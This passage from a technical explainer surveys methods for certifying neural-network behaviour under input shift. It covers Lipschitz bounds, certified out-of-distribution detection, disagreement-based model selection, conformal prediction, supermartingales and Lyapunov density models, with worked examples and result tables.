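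Every ReLU network has such a constant, because it consists of finitely many affine pieces and one of them is the steepest. An upper limit on the constant is easy to compute from the weights, but it can be higher than the true value. In the small network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), each unit changes by at most as much as x does, so adding the two limits gives L = 2. The true constant is 1, because the two changes cancel when both units are active. Plain interval bounds were too wide for the same reason. In a deep network, the upper limit is the product of the limits for the separate layers, so their overestimates multiply too.

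The guarantee weakens in proportion to the distance, even where the network's output is constant. In the first example, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0 at a distance of 0.45. At a distance of 3, the bound allows any output from −5.1 to 6.9. The counter networks A and B, which fit the same four training examples, both have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Their last training example is state 3, with output 1, so the bound for state 10 runs from −13 to 15. This range contains both A's output of 1 and B's output of −1, so it doesn't show whether the counter resets.

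Running the network at 10 and starting the bound there would show what the network does near 10, but not whether its output is correct. Bounding the error also requires assuming that the correct function has some Lipschitz constant M. If the network's error at a training example is e, its error at a distance d is then at most e + (L + M) × d. With e = 0.1, L = 2 and M = 1, the limit is 0.4 at a distance of 0.1 and 9.1 at a distance of 3. The assumption about M concerns the world, so no analysis of the network can establish it. It is false for any task in which the right answer jumps, such as when a controller has to switch to full braking at a certain gap.

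More examples would shorten the distances, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1, and every point must be within 0.2 of some example in every input. This takes three values per input, which makes 9 examples for two inputs, 243 for five, and about 10⁶¹ for a small grayscale image of 128 pixels.

### Guaranteed low confidence around unfamiliar images

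A classifier should give no class a high probability when an image belongs to none of its classes. This requirement is easy to state, but ordinary training doesn't ensure it, and Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 100% far from its training data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, proved limits on confidence for whole regions around unfamiliar images. Each region contains every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

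The GOOD training method uses interval bound propagation. For every pair of classes k and l, it computes an upper bound uₖₗ on how far the score of k can exceed the score of l anywhere in the region. By the softmax formula, the confidence in class k is at most 1 divided by the sum of e^(−uₖₗ) over all classes l, where the term for l = k is 1. If there are ten classes and uₖₗ = 1 for every other class l, the limit is 1/(1 + 9e^(−1)), or about 23%. The highest class confidence can't be lower than 10%, its value when all ten classes are equally probable. Training lowers these bounds on general photographs from a set of 50 million, while the network learns its own classes in the usual way.

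One example is a picture of a chimpanzee, shown to classifiers for ten classes that don't include chimpanzees. An ordinary network was overconfident. A network trained only to have low confidence on unfamiliar photographs did so on the original picture, but became overconfident after a hardly visible change of at most 0.01 per pixel. For a network trained with GOOD, the proof shows that confidence stays at or below 22.7% for every such change.

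The *separation rate* measures this over many images. It is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50%. The *guaranteed* rate replaces the unfamiliar image's confidence with the proved upper limit over the whole region. Networks without such a proof have a guaranteed rate of 0%.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moved the guarantee into a separate, smaller network. This detector estimates the probability q that an image is familiar, and a classifier of any design gives each class a probability p. With K classes, the combined system outputs

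q × p + (1 − q)/K.

Since p can't exceed 1, the confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/K, whatever the classifier outputs. If bound propagation shows that q stays below 5% in a region and there are ten classes, confidence stays below 14.5%. The verifier never has to analyse the large classifier. Meinke and colleagues call the system ProoD. The table shows some results for both methods on kinds of unfamiliar images that neither saw in training.

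| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | ε | Accuracy on familiar images | Separation rate | Guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | handwritten digits | clothing | 0.3 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| GOOD | handwritten digits | handwritten letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| GOOD | house numbers | photographs, 10 classes | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| GOOD | photographs, 10 classes | photographs, 100 other classes | 0.01 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
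| ProoD | photographs, 10 classes | house numbers | 0.01 | 95.0% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| ProoD | photographs, 100 classes | house numbers | 0.01 | 77.2% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| ProoD | animals | flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

The guarantees are strong when the two kinds of image look very different and weak when they are similar. On letters, GOOD separates the two kinds almost perfectly when no guarantee is required, but its guaranteed rate is close to zero. This is partly because the bounds are loose. The strongest attacks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried lowered the rate only to 53.8%, so the true worst case is somewhere between 53.8% and the guaranteed rate. ProoD's bounds are much tighter. No attack could lower its rates more than 1.4 percentage points below those that Meinke and colleagues measured, so a more precise verifier would improve the guarantees only slightly.

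ProoD also prevents high confidence far from the data. The detector's last layer multiplies nonnegative ReLU outputs by negative weights. As an input moves away from the data, those outputs generally grow, so the detector's score falls without limit, q goes to zero, and the probability of every class approaches 1/K. The theorem requires that at least one of the outputs changes with distance, which held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

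These results fall short of what a safety system would need. The system has to compare confidence with a fixed threshold to decide when to switch to a backup controller. Meinke and colleagues report that with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, neither ProoD nor any other method of the time could give a useful limit on the share of altered unfamiliar images that also pass. Both methods also need a large collection of unfamiliar images for training, and each certificate covers only a small region around one image. Dietterich states that no method of anomaly detection in images can be guaranteed to detect all novelty.

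### Using disagreement to choose between networks

As the retrained versions of Aurora showed, networks that do equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, use this to choose which of them to trust on new inputs. Their hypothesis is that there are many ways to be wrong but few ways to be right, so networks that agree on unfamiliar inputs are probably right there. The procedure is:

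1. Train several networks that differ only in their random seed, and keep those that do well under the training conditions.
2. Choose an input domain that extends beyond the training data.
3. For each pair of networks, find the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the domain. The two networks become one query with a shared input, and a verifier checks whether the outputs can differ by at least α. A binary search over α then finds the maximum.
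4. Score each network by its average maximum difference from the others.
5. Remove the quarter with the highest scores, recompute the scores and repeat until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

The method needs no labels for the new inputs and doesn't depend on how often each one occurs. The researchers tested it by simulating all the networks under new conditions and recording which ones failed. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, including another test in which a network learns to add the first two of ten numbers.

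| Task | Training conditions | New conditions | Failed under new conditions | Kept by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | platform from −2.4 to 2.4 | platform positions from −10 to 10 | 11 of 16 | 3 |
| Mountain Car (driving out of a valley) | target at 0.45 | target at 0.9, fast start in the wrong direction | 4 of 16 | 5 |
| Aurora (internet sending rates) | first rate 0.3 to 1.5 times capacity | first rate up to 8 times capacity | 9 of 16 | 3 |
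| Adding two numbers | numbers from −10 to 10 | numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 | 5 of 10 | 3 |

The method kept none of the networks that failed. On Mountain Car this is weak evidence, because five networks chosen at random would include no failures 18% of the time. The chances are about 2% for cart-pole, 6% for Aurora and 8% for addition, so all four results together are very unlikely to be luck. The method also removed many good networks, including seven of the 12 that succeeded on Mountain Car. For addition, the researchers built the pool from the five best and five worst of 50 networks, which made the two groups easier to tell apart than usual.

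An exact search for the largest difference takes a lot of computation. Cart-pole took 48,000 verifier queries, some of which may have run for hours (the limit was 12 hours), so the researchers also tried faster searches. A gradient search found the true maximum for only 56 of the 120 cart-pole pairs, and using its results, the method kept at least one network that failed. Testing 1,000 random inputs led to the same three cart-pole networks as the verifier, but on Mountain Car and Aurora it sometimes left failing networks in the final set.

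The main objection is that networks can agree and still be wrong. Because they share their training data, they may also share whatever mistakes the data encourage. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that the selected networks are correct, and that it assumes a single right solution. In their addition test, the three surviving networks were never off by more than 0.5 on samples from the training range, but their worst errors on samples from the larger range were between 57 and 85. The inputs were 100 times as large, so the errors grew only somewhat faster than the inputs, but a user who needed an error below 1 would have been misled by the networks' agreement. The correct sum is known in this task, so one could have checked the error directly.

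The method can keep the wrong network, as the counter example shows. A third network, C, outputs −1 up to state 2 and 1 from state 3 upwards. It fits the same four training examples as A and B, and it resets the counter from every state above 3. Over the states from 0 to 20, A and B differ by up to 22, A and C by up to 20, and B and C by up to 2. The scores are 21 for A, 12 for B and 11 for C, so the method removes A. B and C then have equal scores, although B lets the counter grow without bound from any state above 3. A scored badly because its output grows to 21, although only the sign affects the counter. If the method compared only the networks' decisions, all three would get the same score, because each pair disagrees in some state, and the method would keep them all.

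A bound on the disagreement between two networks helps prove that one is correct only when the other is already known to be acceptable. Suppose a verifier has shown that an old controller's command is at most −0.5 throughout a region. If a retrained controller's command never differs from the old one by more than 0.2 there, the new command is at most −0.3.

### Describing camera images with a generative model

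When a controller takes camera images as input, its input region should contain every image the camera could produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to generate these images. Their controller uses a camera on the wing to steer a taxiing aircraft along a runway. The aircraft's state is its distance from the centre line and its heading angle.

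The generator takes this state and two extra numbers between −1 and 1, called *latent variables*, and outputs an image. The latent variables account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Katz and colleagues trained the generator as part of a *generative adversarial network*, in which a second network learns to distinguish real images from generated ones and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. They then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes four numbers as input instead of 128 pixels, and an engineer can specify the range of each number.

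From there, the proof works as it would for a controller that receives the state directly. Katz and colleagues divided the states into small cells and used a verifier to bound the steering command in each cell over all values of the latent variables. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. A cell counts as possibly unsafe if it is off the runway or can lead to another possibly unsafe cell. No step leads out of the remaining cells, so together they are an inductive invariant. They report guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds.

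The guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. A generator with too little variety therefore makes the proof easier but less useful, and one of the trained versions showed signs of this problem. To measure how well the generator covers the training images, the researchers searched for the closest image it can produce to each one in the same state. The training images came from a flight simulator and a single 200-metre stretch of one runway. The measured distances give no information about scenes with snow or another aircraft in view.

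The proof also doesn't cover real images that are close, but not identical, to generated ones. A Lipschitz bound could extend it to them. If the controller's Lipschitz constant is L and every real image is within a distance d of a generated one for the same state, the real command differs from the verified one by at most L × d. The proof could then include this difference as a disturbance. This would still require establishing d for images that nobody has collected.

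The proof also required considerable simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how the work on taxiing reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 grayscale images. A smaller network also replaced the original generator, because the verifier couldn't easily handle the generator's layers.

The latent variables in such a generator have no physical meaning, so a proof for all values between −1 and 1 doesn't show which weather or lighting it covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) address this with a generator that takes physical quantities instead, so a range of values corresponds to a range of conditions. The state determines the shapes in the image, and the physical quantities only rescale and shift the values in the generator's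 last layers. They trained it on simulated images labeled with the state and conditions. It reproduced unseen images from the two case studies more faithfully than the earlier generators, one of which had 130 times as many parameters.

They tested verification on emergency braking. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states unresolved with an existing generator of grayscale images, and their procedure resolved all of them. It resolved over 80% with their own generator of colour images, where nobody had previously reported any result. Resolved states include those in cells where sampling found a failure, so these figures are not the share proved safe. The proof lets the conditions change arbitrarily from one image to the next, although training held them fixed during each run. This is stricter than necessary for steady lighting, but the proof is still sound.

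The physical description allows claims about unfamiliar conditions, such as scenes darker than any in the training data. A verifier could still prove such a claim, since the proof requires only the range of values. But the generator is itself a learned network, and there is no evidence that the images it produces outside its own training range look like those the camera would record.

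## What do statistical guarantees give when the inputs shift?

When nobody can describe all the inputs a network might receive, engineers can measure how often it fails on random samples. Like test accuracy, this failure rate applies only to the distribution the samples came from. But engineers can use it to bound the failure rate on a new distribution if they know a limit on how much the two distributions differ.

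### Two simple bounds

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. The inputs on which the network fails are one such set. So if the network fails on 2% of the old inputs and the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.05, it fails on at most 7% of the new inputs.

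A limit on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely an input becomes, gives a different bound. If no input becomes more than 20 times as likely, neither does any set of inputs, so a failure rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 2%. This bound is most useful when failures are rare, because the same ratio could raise a rate of 2% to 40%. By contrast, with a total variation distance of 0.05, even a network that never failed before could fail on 5% of the new inputs.

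Neither bound helps if the new inputs had probability zero before. If a cruise controller's test data contain only closing speeds up to 20 and the car now meets only higher speeds, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the likelihood ratio is infinite. The failure rate could then be anything up to 100%.

Both bounds also require a figure for the size of the shift, which someone has to assume or estimate from new inputs. Samples can easily miss the part of the shift that matters. If one kind of input goes from one in a billion to one in a million, it becomes 1,000 times more likely, but a sample of 10,000 inputs will probably contain none of that kind before or after the change.

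### Certificates for classifiers

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and also runs from 0 to 1. If the old error rate is ε and the distance is at most ρ, the new error rate is at most

ε + 2(1 − ρ²)·√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)·ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε).

For an error rate of 2%, the formula gives 7.8% at a distance of 0.1 and 58% at a distance of 0.5. It doesn't involve the network's weights, so it works for a network of any size. Weber and colleagues applied it to a large image classifier with 1,000 classes and corrected for the limited number of test images.

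One experiment used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red. The classifier learned to rely on the colours, so it was perfect on these images and failed when the colours were swapped. If 10% of the images have swapped colours, the formula gives an error limit of 10%, which is exactly the error rate of a classifier that gets only the swapped images wrong, and all of them. If all the colours are swapped, the distance is 1 and the certificate gives no useful limit.

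The certificate can also be much too cautious. Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes and an error rate of 2%, and one class then grows to 80% of the inputs while the images within each class stay the same. No input becomes more than 1.6 times as likely, so the error rate is at most 3.2%. The Hellinger distance of 0.23 gives a limit of 20%, and the total variation distance of 0.3 gives 32%. These limits are looser because they also cover distributions that concentrate on the network's mistakes. Both distances are easy to calculate here because only the class frequencies change. For changes in the images themselves, Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem.

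Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It stays finite even when the new inputs had probability zero before, but it limits the error only if a small change to an input can't change the network's accuracy much. They ensure this by randomly changing each image, for example in colour, before classifying it. If the random change is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the images shift by σ/4 on average, accuracy falls by at most about 10 percentage points. A version that uses one randomly chosen colour channel has a certified accuracy of 87.1% on small photographs, however large the colour shift.

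These certificates cover only kinds of change chosen in advance and assume that the correct label stays the same. Kumar and colleagues leave harder cases, such as changes in weather, to future work.

A successor, *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), gets the sensitivity from a network verifier. If the verifier proves that the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a Wasserstein shift of d raises the average loss by at most L × d. With L = 2 and d = 0.05, the rise is at most 0.1. The bound again assumes *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer doesn't.

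*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures how different kinds of shift affect systems that answer only when confident enough. In one test, the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, and only 75.3% of the system's answers were correct. Reweighting the old data to match the exact new shares raised the share of correct answers to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

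Reweighting can't help if the requests look the same and only the correct answers have changed, because every likelihood ratio is then 1. After a 5% shift of this kind, recalibrating with new labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of answers. At 10%, the recalibrated system stopped answering. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

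### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to any predictor, chosen so that the resulting range has a guaranteed probability of containing the true value. For a probability of 90%, the procedure could be:

1. Train a predictor.
2. Collect 99 new examples, called the calibration set, and record the size of the predictor's error on each.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, q.
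4. For the next input, output the prediction plus or minus q.

The next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. With 90% probability, it is among the lowest 90, in which case it is at most q. This holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, although q is then larger.

The argument requires the examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the 100 examples is equally probable. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition. If the next input comes from a different distribution, its error may be more likely to rank near the top.

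The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets and inputs. With 99 calibration examples, the true probability for a particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The probability can vary far more between conditions. If 10% of driving is on ice, the range could contain the true value 95% of the time on dry roads but only 45% on ice.

If half of all driving is then on ice, the average falls to 70%. *Weighted* conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration example by its likelihood ratio, so each icy example counts 5 times and each dry one about 0.56 times. But the method requires knowing the ratios, as *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) points out. If icy roads had probability zero during calibration, the calibration set contains no icy examples to reweight.

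Robust conformal prediction requires only a limit on the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. It allows for the shift by using a higher percentile of the calibration errors. For a 90% guarantee, it uses roughly the 95th percentile when the total variation distance is at most 0.05. If the distance could be 0.1 or more, it can't guarantee 90%.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) puts such a range around the system's predicted path and overrides the controller if any path within the range would break the specification. This safety override resembles a shield, but with a statistical guarantee on the prediction instead of a proof.

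### Reachable sets from simulated runs

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, combine robust conformal prediction with reachability analysis. They consider systems that have a simulator but no usable equations:

1. Simulate many runs and train a network to predict a whole run from its initial state.
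2. Use a network verifier to bound the predictions over all initial states.
3. Simulate more runs and record, for each one, the largest scaled prediction error over all variables and time steps.
4. Use robust conformal prediction to choose a limit on this error, and widen the bounds from step 2 accordingly.

The widened set contains an entire real run with the chosen probability if real runs are close enough in distribution to simulated ones. Each run counts as one example because independent runs are exchangeable, but successive states within a run are not.

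Using one error per run also requires far less data. For 12 variables and 50 time steps, an earlier method would calibrate 600 errors separately and divide the permitted 5% failure probability among them, which requires about 12,000 runs. With a single error per run and no shift, 19 runs are enough in principle.

If the total variation distance between real and simulated runs is at most 0.03, a 95% guarantee uses roughly the 98th percentile of the errors and requires at least 50 runs. With this bound, no amount of data can guarantee 97% or more. The user has to supply the 0.03 bound, and simulated runs provide no evidence for it.

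Two papers from 2026 handle input shift differently. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* learns a model of the system and calibrates only the model's error, so new initial states or a new controller affect the guarantee only if they change the size of that error. *When Environments Shift*, which helps a robot plan around other moving agents, assumes a limit on how much the distribution of prediction errors shifts. Under that assumption, its ranges hold for all agents, time steps and predictions at once.

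A set that contains 95% of runs can omit reachable states, whereas an over-approximation includes them all. If a strong gust occurs in 1% of runs, the set can leave out every state that only a gust can produce. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) finds that covering most of the probability gives an accurate picture of the reachable set's shape only under further conditions on the set, the dynamics and the density of the samples. A 95% set also need not be inductive, so it provides no guarantee beyond the period it covers.

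### A small risk at every step

A statistical guarantee for a single step weakens over many steps, unlike an inductive invariant, which every step is certain to preserve. If a controller has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each step, the chance that it fails within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep this below 1%, the chance per step has to be about 0.001%. The real risk can be higher if early errors take the system to unfamiliar states, as in imitation learning.

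Testing can't easily establish such low rates. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher would take about 300 million hours of driving without a death, all in the conditions the claim covers. For a single lorry, that is 34,000 years of continuous driving.

If the probabilities of individual actions are known, a tool can calculate the risk of failure over several steps. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) does this for networks that choose their actions at random. The method groups states into template polyhedra and bounds the probability of each action within a group. It then finds the highest failure probability these bounds allow, which gives an upper bound on the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps.

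### Bounding the chance of ever failing

A *non-negative supermartingale* removes the time limit. It is the probabilistic counterpart of a barrier certificate, a function V of the state that meets three conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the average value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from x is then at most V(x). The bound follows from averaging V over many runs that start at x, each stopped if it reaches an unsafe state. By condition 3, this average never rises above V(x). V is at least 1 for each stopped run and at least 0 for every other run, so the share of stopped runs can't exceed V(x).

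*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to serve as V, using the same counterexample-guided loop as for barrier certificates. In one example, a robot on a line starts at position 10 and moves back by 2 or forward by 1 at each step, with equal probability. It finishes when its position falls below 0 and fails if it goes past 100. An older method that uses linear functions bounded the chance of failure at 9.91%. Networks with three hidden units gave an average bound of 2.68%, and all ten attempts produced a valid certificate.

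The true chance is far smaller, as the function V(x) = g^(x − 101) shows, where g is about 1.618 (the golden ratio). A forward step multiplies V by 1.618 and a backward step multiplies it by 0.382. The two factors average exactly 1, so condition 3 holds. V is 1 at position 101, the first unsafe one, and about 10⁻¹⁹ at position 10. The network's bound is correct but very loose, because three hidden units can only roughly approximate this curve.

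In another example, where a robot moves along the edge of a cliff, the networks lowered the bound from 45.5% to about 6%. On the simplest programs, the linear method gave slightly tighter bounds than the networks and took less than half a second, while the networks took from several seconds to about two minutes.

A supermartingale also depends on the assumed probabilities. If the first robot moves forward with 70% probability instead of 50%, it tends to drift towards the unsafe region, and its chance of failing is about 68%.

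To allow for a limited shift, we can require condition 3 to hold for every forward probability up to 60%. The function g^(x − 101) meets this requirement with g = 1.215, and the chance of failure is then at most about 2 in 100 million. The bound holds even if the probability varies from step to step. A bound based on the shift in whole runs would be much weaker, because raising the forward probability from 50% to 60% produces a total variation distance of 0.1 for one step but about 0.7 for sequences of 100 steps.

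### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Nobody can write down a supermartingale for a large language model answering arbitrary requests. A more modest aim is to estimate how often the model produces a particular output, such as dangerous instructions, on inputs from a given distribution. If 10,000 random inputs from that distribution produce no such output, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%, but this bound is too weak for a model used by millions of people.

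Testers use *importance sampling* to estimate lower rates. They search for inputs that are likely to trigger the output, test those more often, and correct for the extra tests. Suppose the search finds a type of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs and triggers the output 2% of the time. The estimated rate is then 2 in a million. But if the search missed another type, which makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs and always triggers the output, the true rate is 12 in a million. Another 1,000 random inputs would have only a 1% chance of including the missed type.

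Another approach is to extrapolate from the model's internal scores. Suppose the model produces the output only when the output's score exceeds that of the model's usual choice, and on ordinary inputs the output's score is lower by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the difference is normally distributed, the output appears about 3 times in 10 million. If the difference instead follows a logistic distribution, another bell-shaped curve, with the same average and standard deviation, the output appears about 400 times as often.

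Both methods therefore produce estimates rather than upper bounds, and the estimates apply only to the chosen input distribution. A user who looks for requests that trigger the output can make those requests millions of times more common than they were in that distribution.

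## Can a system be kept within the states its data cover?

Engineers can also try to prevent a shift in the inputs instead of bounding its effect. They treat "the training data cover this state" as an invariant and override any command that would violate it. If this works, the network only receives inputs like those it learned from, so its behaviour on other inputs doesn't matter.

The counter with network B already stays within its four covered states, because they lead only to one another. But in most systems, some steps lead out of the covered states.

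### Why a density threshold fails

A *density model* estimates how common each combination of state and action is in the training data. The simplest filter permits an action only if its density is above a threshold. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this filter can fail even when the density and the system are known exactly.

Suppose a system has three states. In A it can stay or move to B, B always leads to C, and the system never leaves C. Most recordings stop as the system leaves B, so C is rare in the data:

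| State and action | Next state | Share of the data | Lowest share from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A, move | B | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| B, move | C | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| C, stay | C | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the filter permits the move from A to B, which is more common in the data than staying. B is also well covered, but its only action leads to C, which is below the threshold. Once the system is in B, no command can keep it within the set of states that pass, A and B, so the set is not inductive. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for safety constraints when a system's controls are limited.

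Planning several steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a planner starts at 0, gets a reward for moving right and looks 10 steps ahead. Each of the 10 steps in either direction makes up 1/22 of the data. At the left end, all the data show the system staying put. At the right end, the data are spread over, say, 1,000 actions, each with only 1/22,000 of the total. The planner's first 10 steps to the right all pass the threshold, so it moves right. After the first step, the data contain no way back. A similar example exists however many steps the planner looks ahead.

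### Adding the dynamics to the density

A *Lyapunov density model* replaces the density of an action with the lowest density the system will meet from then on, if it acts as well as possible. Let P(s, a) be the density of action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. The model is a function G that satisfies

G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }.

The term −log P is high where data are rare. To compute G, one starts with G = −log P and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. The last column of the table gives the result as a share of the data. In the first round, the value for moving from B falls from 0.33 to 0.02, and the value for moving from A falls from 0.40 to 0.33. In the second round, the value for moving from A also falls to 0.02, and further rounds change nothing. With a threshold of 0.1, the only permitted action is now to stay in A.

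If G(s, a) ≤ −log c, the current density is at least c, and some action a′ in the next state s′ also satisfies G(s′, a′) ≤ −log c. By induction, the system can continue forever without the density falling below c. The permitted combinations form a controlled invariant set, and Kang and colleagues prove that, for a continuous G, it is the largest one possible at that threshold. The proof assumes that the system is deterministic and starts with a permitted action.

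The size of the invariant set depends on how the data were produced. In one example, a system spirals outwards unless something controls it. If the data come from random commands centred on zero, the invariant set for a high density is a tiny region around the centre. If they come from a noisy controller that stabilises the system, the set contains most of the high-density region.

### How learning errors weaken the guarantee

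In practice, both P and G are learned. Suppose P is exact and G has an average error of at most δ over the data. The argument of Kang and colleagues guarantees a density of only c × e^(−δ/c) instead of the threshold c. With δ = 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 gives a guaranteed density of 0.037, but a threshold of 0.01 gives less than 0.000001. The bound divides δ by c because a small average error still allows a large error in a rare state. The bound also shows only that suitable actions exist, not that the learned controller will choose them.

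When training uses a discount factor, which gives less weight to later steps, the guarantee weakens over time even without learning errors. With a threshold of 0.1 and a factor of 0.99, the guaranteed density is about 0.002 after 100 steps and 10⁻¹⁵² after 500. Kang and colleagues used no discount in two of their three experiments.

Their bound on δ appears to contain a mistake. It multiplies the training error by the largest factor by which density can rise during a run, but the proof needs the largest factor by which it can fall. In the three-state example, the density can rise only 1.6-fold, from 0.25 to 0.40, but it can fall 20-fold, from 0.40 to 0.02. An error of 1 in G at C adds 0.02 to the average error. The recursion then copies the error of 1 to both moves that lead towards C, which raises the average to 0.75.

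### Hopping, landing and insulin

Kang and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a one-legged robot hopping to a target, a spacecraft landing on a pad, and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. The data sets contained between 1 and 8.5 million steps. The controller planned with a learned model of the system and was constrained by the Lyapunov density model, a plain density threshold, a limit on the disagreement between five learned models, or nothing. With the best threshold for each method, the Lyapunov density model gave the highest reward on all three tasks.

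The threshold had a large effect on the hopping robot. The robot fell over with the loosest setting, reached the target with a middle setting, and stood still with the strictest, which kept it close to its data but didn't accomplish the task.

Two details of the experiments probably helped the method. The planner looked only one step ahead, the setting in which a plain density threshold is weakest. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also assigned a low density by hand to points where a run ended early, such as when the robot fell, so the model learned partly from knowledge of failures and not just from how common each state was.

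### Filters for robots with cameras

Camera images have too many pixels for these calculations, so researchers usually have a network compress each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) uses only safe demonstrations to train a function of the latent state that works like a barrier certificate. Training raises the function's value at demonstrated states and lowers it at artificial states just outside the data. Each artificial state is the predicted result, one step later, of an action the demonstrators would rarely choose. Training also limits how fast the function can fall along the demonstrated runs. In use, the filter considers the commands that respect this limit and picks the one closest to the controller's.

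They tested the filter on a robot in a room with an obstacle and a car in a corridor with four corners. The unfiltered controllers simply headed for a goal or drove straight ahead. The table shows the share of time spent in a collision or, for the robot, outside the room. For the two comparison filters, it gives the best result over three thresholds.

| Task | No filter | Barrier function | Density of actions | Disagreement between models |
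|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a room | 46.7% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 42.9% |
| Car in a corridor | 81.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 78.6% |

The density filter also changed the controller's commands more, by a factor of 1.7 for the robot and 2.7 for the car. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the density filter used the true state instead of images but let the original command through if none of 200 random alternatives passed. Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that training enforces the conditions only at a finite number of points, so they have no proof that any set is invariant.

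*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses a different weakness. Its filter relies on a *world model*, a network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In an unfamiliar situation, this model can predict a familiar outcome. In one test, the data never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden region. When a predicted run entered that region, the model predicted that the car would be in a safe place elsewhere. The density of the predicted state can't reveal this error, because that state is common in the data.

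Their method, UNISafe, therefore measures the uncertainty of each step. Five or ten networks predict the next latent state, and UNISafe computes how much they disagree beyond the system's ordinary noise. A step counts as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a limit or a classifier trained on labelled failures flags it. The filter then uses a recursion much like the one for G to learn which states inevitably lead to either kind of failure, and it overrides commands that would lead to those states.

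Conformal prediction sets the limit. In the simulated tasks, it guarantees with 95% probability that a new run from the training distribution has at least 95% of its steps below the limit. This restricts false alarms, but it doesn't bound the share of unfamiliar steps that pass.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull out the middle one of three stacked blocks without dropping the top one. Each row covers 1,000 random starts:

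| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe, with density instead of disagreement | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| UNISafe, without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

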